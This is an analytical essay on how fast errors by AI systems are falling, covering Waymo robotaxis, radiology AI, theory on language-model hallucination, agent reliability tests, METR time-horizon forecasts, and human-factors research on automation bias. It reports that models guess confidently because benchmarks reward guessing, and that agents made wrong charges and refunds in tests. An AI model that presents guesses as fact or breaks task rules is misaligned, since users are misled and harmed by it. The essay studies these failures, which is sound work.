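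Those people can also be wrong. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan a message asking whether this was "a school bus with active signals". The worker answered "No", and the car illegally drove past the bus, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Critics of human partners warn about this kind of mistake. But the software had requested the advice, and it did not reject the answer even though the bus's stop arms were still out.

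The software has also made this mistake without any known human prompting. In an earlier case described by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, a Waymo stopped for a school bus and then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the Austin school district counted five incidents in November 2025, after an update meant to fix the problem. In December, Waymo announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles for another update, but more incidents followed in January. Because the cars share a program, one correction can reach all of them, but they can also all have the same fault until the correction works.

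### The radiologists who kept their jobs

Radiology, the medical speciality that interprets scans, shows the risk of concluding too quickly from a machine's accuracy that a human job will end. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he allowed it might take ten.

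Hospitals kept hiring radiologists after Hinton's 2016 forecast. Steve Lohr (2025) reported in the New York Times article *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had since grown by 55 per cent, to more than 400 radiologists. Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction.

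In *The algorithm will see you now*, Deena Mousa (2025) gives several reasons why radiologists are still employed. Programs that do well on test images often do worse in hospitals with different equipment and patients, and many detect only one or a few conditions. Regulators and insurers make it hard to use a program without a doctor. Radiologists also spend much of their time on other work, such as talking to patients and colleagues. And when scans become quicker to read, doctors may order more of them. Only the point about hospital performance directly concerns machine error. Radiologists could still have plenty to do even if a program never made a mistake, so their continued employment does not prove that the machines are inaccurate. The human error rate is therefore only one of the things that decide whether a person stays in the job.

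Hospitals usually give a radiologist the AI's findings and have both work on the same image, but in several trials doctors with AI did no better than the AI alone. In *Beyond Assistance* (2025), Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol, who both study medical AI, suggest separating the roles. The AI could prepare the patient's history before the radiologist reads the scan, or the radiologist could read the scan first and the AI could then draft the report. They also suggest dividing the cases, so that the AI handles some alone, doctors handle others alone, and the two work together only on the rest.

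Dividing the cases between the AI and doctors keeps reviewers from overturning correct answers, but it depends on sending each case to the right place. If the AI is confident and wrong, no doctor will see the scan. A hospital could have doctors check a random sample of the AI's cases, but to show that the AI's error rate is below 0.1 per cent, they would have to read about 3,000 scans and find no mistakes. That would use up some of the time that dividing the cases was meant to save.

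### Rare and costly errors

A system with a lower average error rate can still do more harm. Suppose doctors miss 100 of 1,000 slow-growing tumours and 5 of 100 aggressive ones, while an AI misses 50 and 20. The AI makes 70 errors and the doctors make 105, but the AI misses four times as many of the tumours most likely to kill. People who think machine errors are a passing problem therefore have to show that errors are falling in rare, dangerous cases as well as in common ones.

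Waymo has gone a long way towards showing this for serious injuries, where its reduction is larger than for injuries in general. Its cars had no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in 67 million miles in Los Angeles, and the company estimates that human drivers would have had 11. Allowing for chance, Waymo's true average over that distance is probably no more than three.

There is still too little evidence on deaths. Waymo says its cars have not driven far enough to reveal a statistically significant difference. The Los Angeles Times lists three fatal crashes that involved Waymo cars, none of which appeared to be Waymo's fault. The school-bus violations appear in the crash figures only if somebody is hit, and there is no rate for human drivers to compare them with. Five other vehicles passed the same bus in Austin that morning, so human drivers may be no better.

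Showing that a machine no longer needs a human partner also requires comparing its performance with and without human help. For Waymo, that would mean publishing how often remote staff intervene, in what kinds of situations, and how often their advice prevents or causes a mistake.

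## How fast AI errors are falling

Chatbots and agents have no safety record like Waymo's, because their work has no common unit such as a mile and few of their mistakes reach a public database. Evidence on how fast their errors are falling comes instead from mathematics, which can show whether a kind of error has to persist, and from tests that researchers repeat on successive releases.

### Why language models make things up

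A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

Kalai and colleagues trace such answers to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. The resulting "base model" assigns a probability to every possible statement, and training pushes each probability towards how often the statement appears in the text. They prove that a base model will produce some errors even if the text contains none.

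The proof turns the model into a classifier that must decide which statements are valid. Half of the statements come from the training text and are therefore valid, and the other half are picked at random from all the plausible errors. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and rejects it otherwise.

This classifier can make two kinds of mistake. It may accept errors. Each error it accepts has a probability above 1/|E|, so if it accepts a tenth of all possible errors, the model must generate those errors more than a tenth of the time. It may also reject valid statements. Suppose that the ones it rejects make up a tenth of the training text. A model that matches the text overall will then spend about a tenth of its own output on statements the classifier rejects. Few of these can be valid, because each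 has a tiny probability and, on a subject such as birthdays, there are far more wrong statements than right ones. Most of that tenth must therefore be errors. Adding the two kinds of mistake gives

model's error rate ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ is the mismatch between the model and the text in how much probability lies above the threshold. The 2 appears because each kind of mistake affects only half of the pile. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large mismatch could improve its training score just by rescaling its probabilities.

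A base model will make errors wherever valid and invalid statements are hard to tell apart. It can learn spelling, which follows patterns. But birthdays follow no pattern, so if its training text never mentions someone's birthday, nothing distinguishes the right date from the 364 wrong ones.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such gaps a model has by looking at facts that appear exactly once in the training text. They build on Turing's method for estimating the chance of meeting something new. A birdwatcher who has seen many species only once is more likely to meet a new one than a birdwatcher who has seen every species on their list dozens of times. By the same reasoning, if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear only once in the text, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

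The exact bound is a little weaker. With at least 99 per cent probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples that are one-off facts, |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question, and N is the number of training examples. With s at 20 per cent, 364 wrong dates and δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum is about 18 per cent for 100 million examples but less than 8 per cent for one million.

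Other hallucinations have causes that better models can remove. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

### Why models keep guessing

After pretraining, developers could train a model to admit when it does not know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

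Suppose two models take a test of 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and both answer the same 80 correctly. The first responds "I don't know" to the other 20 and scores 80. The second guesses, gets about five of them right and scores about 85. The second model ranks higher, although it gave about 15 wrong answers and the first gave none.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in each question's instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability c of being right would then score an average of c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) points by answering, which is positive only if c is greater than t. At a target of 90 per cent, each wrong answer loses nine points, so the guessing model would fall to −50, while the other would still score 80. They want the most widely used tests to adopt this rule, because a separate hallucination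 test would have little influence if all the others still rewarded guessing.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

A model that can abstain can avoid hallucinating entirely. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that answers questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Its zero error rate is consistent with the bound because its output is very unlike ordinary text, which makes δ large.

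They offer this example in reply to several works that call hallucination inevitable, including a 2024 paper by Xu and colleagues. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, can also give that impression, but its result applies only to calibrated models. A base model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the text it learned from, but later training can change that.

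Kalai and colleagues cite other proofs, by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues, that for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. The database system fits this result, since it avoids errors by answering very few questions. A useful assistant has to answer far more, and the theorems do not determine how often it would need to decline to answer.

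Hallucination could fall quickly if developers changed what they reward, or slowly if users preferred a confident guess to no answer. Letting a model search the web also helps, but the usual grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful. The theory is about false statements, so it has little bearing on other errors, such as an agent deleting the wrong files.

### Reliability has improved less than accuracy

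Rabanser and colleagues tested whether agents built on newer models are more dependable as well as more capable. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning through several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

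Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words where they could, so the remaining variation came from the computing process. They also reworded each task in five ways, gave software tools a 20 per cent chance of failing, and changed details such as date formats. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and another AI model checked the record for broken rules.

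Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but the overall reliability score rose only slightly. The gain was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The four dimensions also changed at different rates:

| Dimension | What the tests found |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Low in all models; agents often failed tasks they had completed on another run, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones |
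| Robustness | High for tool failures and format changes, but many models still did worse when a task was reworded |
| Predictability | Stated confidence came closer to actual success rates, but on GAIA it became no better at separating successes from failures |
| Safety | The newest models broke far fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation |

In the predictability results for τ-bench, most agents' confidence was no better than chance for choosing which results to accept, so it was little help in deciding which outputs to check. Even a perfectly calibrated agent can have this problem. If an agent is right 80 per cent of the time and always reports 80 per cent confidence, its confidence doesn't show which fifth of its work is wrong.

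Errors can fall quickly even when reliability improves slowly. Rabanser and colleagues designed their reliability measures to be independent of accuracy, and an agent that always fails a task scores 1 for consistency. If the next version completes that task in half of its runs, it makes half as many errors, but its consistency score drops to 0. Some of the slow progress in reliability may therefore come from agents that now sometimes complete tasks they used to fail every time. The researchers accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be reliable, but say that current agents are far from perfect.

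Their finding still matters to people who want to leave an agent unsupervised. They point out that an agent that completes 90 per cent of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. The evidence comes from only two sets of tasks, one of them very small, with a single software set-up for each, so other agents built on the same models could do better or worse.

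### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, measures progress by the length of task an agent can complete. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and mostly uses the average time of those who succeed as the length of the task. An agent makes six attempts at each task. METR fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the lengths at which it is 50 and 80 per cent, which it calls time horizons. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that these measure how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

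A system's 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time on average, but its chance of success can vary between tasks of that length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of METR's data which found that the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time is 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the length at which a single run does. It would have been four times shorter if all tasks of the same length were equally hard and the agent had a constant chance of failing in each minute.

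METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the 50 per cent horizon had doubled every 207 days and the 80 per cent horizon every 204 days. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimates that the 50 per cent horizon has doubled faster, every 131 days, for models released from 2023 onwards. Longer horizons mean fewer failures on tasks of a fixed length, so the error rate on this kind of work has been falling quickly.

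### The constant-hazard model

A time horizon is not itself an error rate, and most people would not hand over work to an agent that fails half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to convert one into the other. He suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with the minutes measured in human working time. Statisticians call this chance of failure the hazard. If it is constant, success declines like the radioactivity of a decaying element:

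probability of success = 2^(−t/T)

Here t is the length of the task and T is the agent's 50 per cent horizon, which acts as its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 per cent chance of completing two days' work.

Ord's explanation is that a long task has many steps and that failing any one fails the whole task. If so, agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. Ord's model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two.

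An agent with a 50 per cent horizon of T completes tasks of length T × ln(p)/ln(0.5) with probability p. By this formula, an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours has an 80 per cent horizon of about 5.2 hours and a 99 per cent horizon of about 14 minutes. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its current tasks do not test such agents well. It added this warning on 8 May 2026, along with its result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

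METR reports an 80 per cent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 40 per cent shorter than the constant-hazard model predicts from a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours, and the gap is wider if the true 50 per cent horizon is longer. The result is consistent with METR's original paper, in which 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 per cent ones. The agent therefore fails more often on tasks of a few hours than a constant hazard implies, and probably on still shorter tasks too.

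Ord has since changed his mind. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a reanalysis of METR's data that used a more flexible formula, known as a Weibull curve:

probability of success = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

When k is 1, this is the constant-hazard model. When k is below 1, the success rate falls more steeply at first and more gradually later. The reanalysis found that k was below 1 for every AI model, usually about 0.6, and had barely changed as models improved. Ord concluded that 99 per cent horizons are probably shorter than his first model predicted, and that they are "deeply uncertain".

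### A forecast for one-hour tasks

The constant-hazard model is still a useful starting point for a forecast because anyone can check the arithmetic. With T at 16 hours, a one-hour task fails with probability 1 − 2^(−1/16), or 4.2 per cent. For that rate to fall to 0.1 per cent, T would have to rise 43-fold to about 693 hours, which is about 5.4 doublings. If T doubles every four months, the failure rate would reach 1 per cent after about eight months and 0.1 per cent after about 22 months, in early 2028 counting from METR's May 2026 update. It would take another 13 months to fall to 0.01 per cent.

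This forecast is probably too optimistic because it ignores the shortfall in the 80 per cent horizon. The table compares it with two curves that pass through both 16 hours at 50 per cent and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80 per cent. One is a Weibull curve with k = 0.69. The other is a log-logistic curve, the type METR uses, in which the probability of success is 1/(1 + (t/T)^β), with β = 0.84. Both calculations assume that the curve keeps its shape as T grows.

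| Curve | Failures on one-hour tasks now | 99% horizon now | Time until 0.1% of one-hour tasks fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 4.2% | 14 minutes | 22 months |
| Log-logistic | 8.8% | 4 minutes | 31 months |
| Weibull | 9.7% | 2 minutes | 39 months |

All three curves agree at 16 hours, but the last two give failure rates on one-hour tasks more than twice the constant-hazard model's and add nine to 17 months to the forecast. Curves fitted to all of METR's tasks can disagree even more about high reliability. Ord reports that one Weibull fit puts the 99 per cent horizon at a twentieth of the log-logistic estimate, and that the data do not show which is right.

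### What could break the forecast

The starting point is uncertain because METR has too few suitable tasks to tell whether an agent's horizon is 16 hours or much longer. By mid-August 2026, it had added no newer model to its chart. The estimates also change with the tasks used. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent. Zhao cites another reanalysis, in which allowing tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty changes 80 per cent horizons by about a factor of ten.

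Growth may also slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January update, attributes the recent pace to developers spending more of their computing budget on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. It predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once this training uses a large share of the budget. If each doubling took seven months, as METR first estimated, the constant-hazard forecast would lengthen from 22 months to 38 and the Weibull forecast from 39 months to 68.

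Another assumption is that failures keep falling at the same rate as they become rarer. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have followed similar trends to each other. But it has not measured a 99 per cent horizon. Doing so would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If one job in 200 lacks information the agent needs and cannot obtain, the failure rate will stay near 0.5 per cent however long the horizon becomes, unless the agent asks for help and the tester counts that as a success.

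METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. It expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. An agent with a 16-hour horizon in software might have a one-hour horizon in another job, and at four months per doubling it would take 16 months to reach 16 hours there. The professionals METR timed also knew little about each project in advance, so a task that METR counts as two hours long might take someone who already knows the project much less.

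Even if the forecast is right about one-hour tasks, users may not see fewer failures. On the constant-hazard model, the failure rate depends only on the ratio of task length t to horizon T. If people double the length of the tasks they assign each time the horizon doubles, failures will be as common as before, and each one may waste more work. This could help explain why agents still seem error-prone to people who keep giving them more ambitious tasks.

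### Whether failure becomes likelier as a task goes on

Researchers also disagree about whether agents become less likely to fail as they progress through a task. When Ord accepted the new curve, he concluded that they do. Zhao argues that METR's curve cannot show this, because it combines tasks of different difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 50 per cent chance of failure in every hour and the other half carry none. In the first hour, 25 per cent of runs fail. In the second, only 17 per cent of the remaining runs fail, because a larger share of them are on the easy tasks. The hourly failure rate seems to fall, although it is constant within every task.

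Running the same task several times helps separate the two explanations. If each task has a constant hazard, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. If the hazard rises during tasks, two successes are more common than that. Zhao applies this test to METR's data and finds no evidence of a falling hazard and some evidence of a rising one in five leading models. On the newer set of tasks, however, the result depends on how METR estimated task length, and it disappears for tasks that people were timed completing. The analysis also assumes that hard tasks are equally common at every length. It is a preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding, though Zhao says he checked the results himself.

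*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports a rising hazard for agents making business decisions over many steps. It found that performance could collapse within as few as 16 self-chosen steps, and it advises companies to plan for lower success rates than a constant hazard would predict.

The forecast for one-hour tasks uses only the average failure rate, so it does not depend on which view is correct. The dispute matters more to people who organise long jobs. On the constant-hazard model with T at 16 hours, an eight-hour task fails 29 per cent of the time, and dividing it into eight one-hour tasks does not change that rate if nobody checks the parts. If a check after each hour caught every failure and allowed one fresh attempt, only about 1.4 per cent of the eight-hour tasks would fail. The actual gain would be smaller, because real checks miss some errors and an agent that fails once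 is more likely to fail again on the same part. If the hazard rises as a task goes on, starting afresh after each check could reduce failures further.

### Measurements that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be the failure rate of each new release on real work. A company could take a random sample of the jobs it gives to an agent, remove any risk of real damage, and run each job several times with every new version. People would judge the results by a standard fixed in advance and record how serious each failure was. The jobs would have to stay the same length, or the company could not tell whether the agent had improved or the work had changed. Some of the jobs should be new each time, in case developers have trained the model on the old ones.

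Such a study would need about 1,100 separate tasks for each release to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 4 per cent to 2 per cent, at the usual level of statistical significance. METR's newer set has 228. Repeating the same tasks is no substitute for adding new ones. According to Zhao, all the runs gave the same result for 83 per cent of the agent-task pairs in METR's data, so another run often adds little information.

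Zhao also proposes testing agents on shorter and longer versions of the same task, which would show directly whether failure becomes more likely as the work goes on. Researchers could insert a mistake partway through and see whether the agent notices and corrects it. Unlike METR's current data, this would distinguish an agent that makes few mistakes from one that makes many but recovers from them.

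## Whether people notice the errors of a machine that is usually right

Dividing a long job into parts and checking each one helps only if the checker notices the errors. The checker is often a person, and people expect errors less as a machine makes fewer of them, which makes the remaining errors harder to notice. Human-factors researchers have studied this problem for more than forty years, mostly with pilots, plant operators and students in those roles.

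### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. It describes designers who think the human operators of industrial plants are unreliable and try to remove them from the system. The designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operators the rest, which may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks". Operators usually still have to monitor the automatic system, and take over or call for help when it is not working.

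Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators therefore need an alarm to alert them to problems, but somebody still has to notice if the alarm stops working. An operator whose equipment has worked well for a long time is unlikely to notice. Making operators log the readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

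Bainbridge called the human monitor's task impossible. Even an operator whose attention never flagged could not check each decision as it happens, because a computer can take more measurements into account than a person can, and decide faster. The operator can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. If the designers chose a computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

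Taking over is hard for related reasons. Skills fade without use, and someone who has not been controlling a process has no up-to-date picture of it. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no time for this, and something has usually gone wrong by then, so the job needs more skill than normal. She suspects that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, might need the greatest investment in training.

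Her claim about the half-hour limit is stronger than the evidence for it. In Norman Mackworth's experiments of the 1940s, people spent two hours watching a pointer step round a blank dial and reported the occasional double step. They missed about 16 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour and 26 to 28 per cent in each later half-hour. That is a serious decline, but they still caught nearly three in four. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (Sharpe and Tyndall, 2025) argues that perfect vigilance is theoretically impossible, which is easier to defend than the claim that effective monitoring is impossible.

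### Monitoring alongside other work

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how well people monitor an automated task while doing other tasks themselves. Volunteers used a simplified flight simulator in which they kept a marker on target and managed fuel by hand. An automatic system corrected most of the faults that showed on the engine gauges, and the volunteers had to correct the rest.

There were 16 faults in every ten minutes. The system always corrected 14 of them (87.5 per cent) for some volunteers and nine (56 per cent) for others. For the rest, it switched between the two rates every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had a constant reliability caught around a third of its failures, while those whose system kept switching caught around four-fifths.

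In a further experiment, volunteers who only had to monitor the gauges detected failures very efficiently, whether the system's reliability was constant or variable. This supports Bainbridge's conclusion but not her main reason for it, since the volunteers could watch the gauges well for a session. The volunteers who missed failures did so because they had other work to do and little reason to look up from that work when the machine behaved steadily.

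This kind of experiment is good evidence about causes, because the researchers decide who gets which machine and know about every failure. It is much weaker evidence of how often people miss failures at work. Even the better system left two faults uncorrected every ten minutes, whereas a pilot or plant operator may go years without a serious one. The volunteers also had no experience of the job and faced no consequences for missing a fault.

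### Errors of omission and commission

A machine can mislead people by staying silent or by giving wrong advice. Researchers say that a person makes an error of omission by failing to act because the machine raised no alert, and an error of commission by following a wrong recommendation without checking it against other information. In a report to NASA, Skitka, in *Automation*, asked whether people are less vigilant with automation than without it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published an experiment on the question in 1999, *Does automation bias decision-making?*

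Students flew a simulated aircraft and had to respond to certain events on its gauges. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew the aid was not perfect and the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, they responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid recommended the wrong action, they followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

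The omission result is the more informative of the two because it includes a comparison with people who did the same task without the aid. They almost never missed an event, so the events were not hard to see. But the comparison covers only the occasions when the aid failed. Someone deciding whether to install the aid would also need to know how many events it helped people catch in ordinary use.

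Professional pilots also made both kinds of error. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots missed about half of the automation failures that nothing prompted them to notice. When a warning message reported an engine fire but the other instruments showed a healthy engine, all the pilots who encountered this shut the engine down. Most of them later remembered seeing other signs of fire that had not been there. Interviews after an accident may therefore be a poor guide to what an operator checked.

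### Why people miss rare things

People can miss errors just because they are rare, even when no machine is involved. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in 100 did.

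Part of this is a sensible response to the odds. Suppose an observer has to decide whether an unclear shape is a target. To keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible, they should report a target only if the shape is more likely under "target" than under "no target" by a factor of at least

(1 − p)/p × cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

where p is the share of images that contain a target. If both mistakes cost the same, the factor is 1 when half of the images contain a target and 99 when one in 100 does. An observer who demands stronger evidence will miss more targets but will make fewer mistakes overall. This is the wrong policy for an airport, where a miss is far worse than a false alarm. If it is 99 times worse, the factor is 1 again and the observer should be as ready to report a target as when half of the bags contain one.

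Habit also accounts for some of the extra misses, since people who see hundreds of empty images may press "no" before they have finished looking. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, let people take back their previous answer, the extra misses largely disappeared. In later studies, a chance to correct mistakes helped much less in harder searches that resembled luggage screening.

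The effect also occurs among professionals at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added mammograms with known cancers to the normal work of a breast-screening clinic, where fewer than one case in 100 is cancer. Radiologists missed 30 per cent of the added cancers, compared with 12 per cent when the same images were read in a set where half the cases were cancers. A person who checks an AI system with a 1 per cent error rate is looking for targets about as rare as cancers in the clinic.

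### How attention moves away from the machine

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) combines these findings in a model with attention as the common cause. In the model, a person has several tasks, one of which a machine performs well. Neglecting a manual task has immediate consequences and neglecting the automated one usually has none, so the person checks the machine less often. Because the machine is right, nothing bad happens, and the person learns that skipping checks is safe. They check less and less until the machine fails. If they notice the failure, they trust the machine less and check more for a time; otherwise they keep skipping checks.

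The model applies similarly to advice. Someone who receives a recommendation may look at less of the other evidence, or look at it without taking it in. In some experiments, people called up every reading they needed to recognize that a diagnosis was wrong, but followed the diagnosis anyway. A record that someone opened the right screen is therefore weak evidence that they checked the advice.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from their review that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that practice alone doesn't cure it. This may be because the machine is nearly always right in ordinary practice, so people mostly learn that they need not check. The review also found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. A second reviewer may add little if both people see the same recommendation before making their own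 judgment.

How much harm this does also depends on how much of the work the machine has taken over. It might only collect information, or it might also analyse it, choose an action and carry it out. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. With more automation, people performed better and had less work as long as the machine functioned. But they understood the situation less well, and they did worse when the machine failed. These losses were most likely once the machine went beyond analysing information and began choosing actions. That is roughly the difference between a chatbot that explains an error message and an agent that decides how to fix the error.

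The pattern may not hold in every workplace. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports no such pattern among licensed nuclear operators in realistic control-room simulators. Trained crews with detailed displays and established routines may stay better informed than students doing a simplified task. The meta-analysis is good evidence of a risk, but its averages do not predict what will happen to a particular crew.

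### When checking less is sensible

Calling someone complacent means saying that they check too little, which requires a standard for how much checking is enough. The psychologist Neville Moray made this point for years. He and Inagaki wrote that "to claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator", a passage quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance. Operators with ten instruments can look at only one at a time. Even if they divide their glances perfectly, some faults will appear and vanish while they are looking elsewhere, so a missed fault does not prove that they looked too seldom. To show that they did, researchers have to compare how often they looked with how often an ideal operator would have.

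A simple rule shows what an ideal operator would consider. A check is worth making if

chance of an error × chance that the check catches it × harm prevented > cost of the check

Suppose one in 1,000 of a software agent's actions is wrong and does £2,000 of damage, and a one-minute check catches 80 per cent of such errors. Each check prevents £1.60 of damage on average, so the user should check if a minute of their time costs £1. If a new version is wrong only once in 10,000 actions, the same check prevents only 16p of damage and the user should stop checking. An observer might then call them complacent, and they would look negligent when the agent made a mistake.

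But under the same rule, they should still check some actions. Checking a command that could do £100,000 of damage is worth £8 even with the better version. People should therefore check more selectively as machines improve. But habits learned on harmless actions may carry over to destructive ones, because both kinds of request look alike on the screen. Grigorev, for example, approved the deletion of his live site during an ordinary clean-up session.

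Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, made the broader objection that complacency is a folk model, an everyday notion that only looks like a scientific explanation. Saying that a pilot missed a fault through complacency relabels the miss without identifying anything more specific to measure. And nothing could refute the explanation if the only sign of complacency is the missed fault it is supposed to explain. People also apply the idea to situations it was never meant to cover. Dekker and Hollnagel recommended studying what people do instead of inferring their states of mind.

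Part of this criticism applies to the 1993 experiment. Parasuraman and colleagues showed that people missed more failures when the machine's reliability was constant than when it varied, so better detection was possible. They did not establish how often an ideal operator would have checked the gauges, given the other tasks. Skitka and colleagues likewise showed that people missed more events with an aid than without one, but not that users of the aid divided their attention badly.

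Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, came closest to meeting Moray's demand. They calculated the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing it. In their model, the best pattern of checking was the same however reliable the automation was. They applied the model to existing data and found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than other participants, as the complacency theory predicts. But these people became more efficient over time, which Bagheri and Jamieson considered inconsistent with complacency as the cause of their poor monitoring. Judgments of efficiency depend on the penalties in the model, and in real work somebody would have to decide how serious a missed fault is.

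Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, used a different standard. They gave 24 people an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated process plant, and recorded how much of the information needed to verify each diagnosis the participants looked at. On average, participants looked at too little to know whether the aid was right, and those who followed a false diagnosis tended to have checked the least. This is the kind of measure Dekker and Hollnagel asked for, because it records behaviour separately from the outcome. But the standard is still complete checking, which may take more effort than it is worth.

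Some people who neglect a reliable machine may not be doing so in order to do other work well. *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, a review by Gawron (2019), describes an experiment in which forty students first answered a questionnaire about their attitudes to automation, meant to measure their potential for complacency. Those with high scores were worse at monitoring the automated system, and they were also worse at a manual tracking task, which ought to have benefited if they had neglected the system to concentrate on it. However, high scorers also reported more boredom and more everyday lapses of attention, so the questionnaire may partly measure general inattentiveness.

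Twenty years after their first critique, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) added in *The ironies of 'human factors'* that research on human error neglects the errors people prevent. They argue that designers never fully anticipate how work is done, and that systems function because people adapt to fill the gaps. In one hospital, anaesthetic teams had to reconfigure a new monitoring display before every heart operation so that they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. This became so routine that they called the result the "normal" screen. Nobody files a report when such an adjustment works, so a count of missed failures is not a fair measure of what a human monitor contributes.

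### Doctors who received wrong advice

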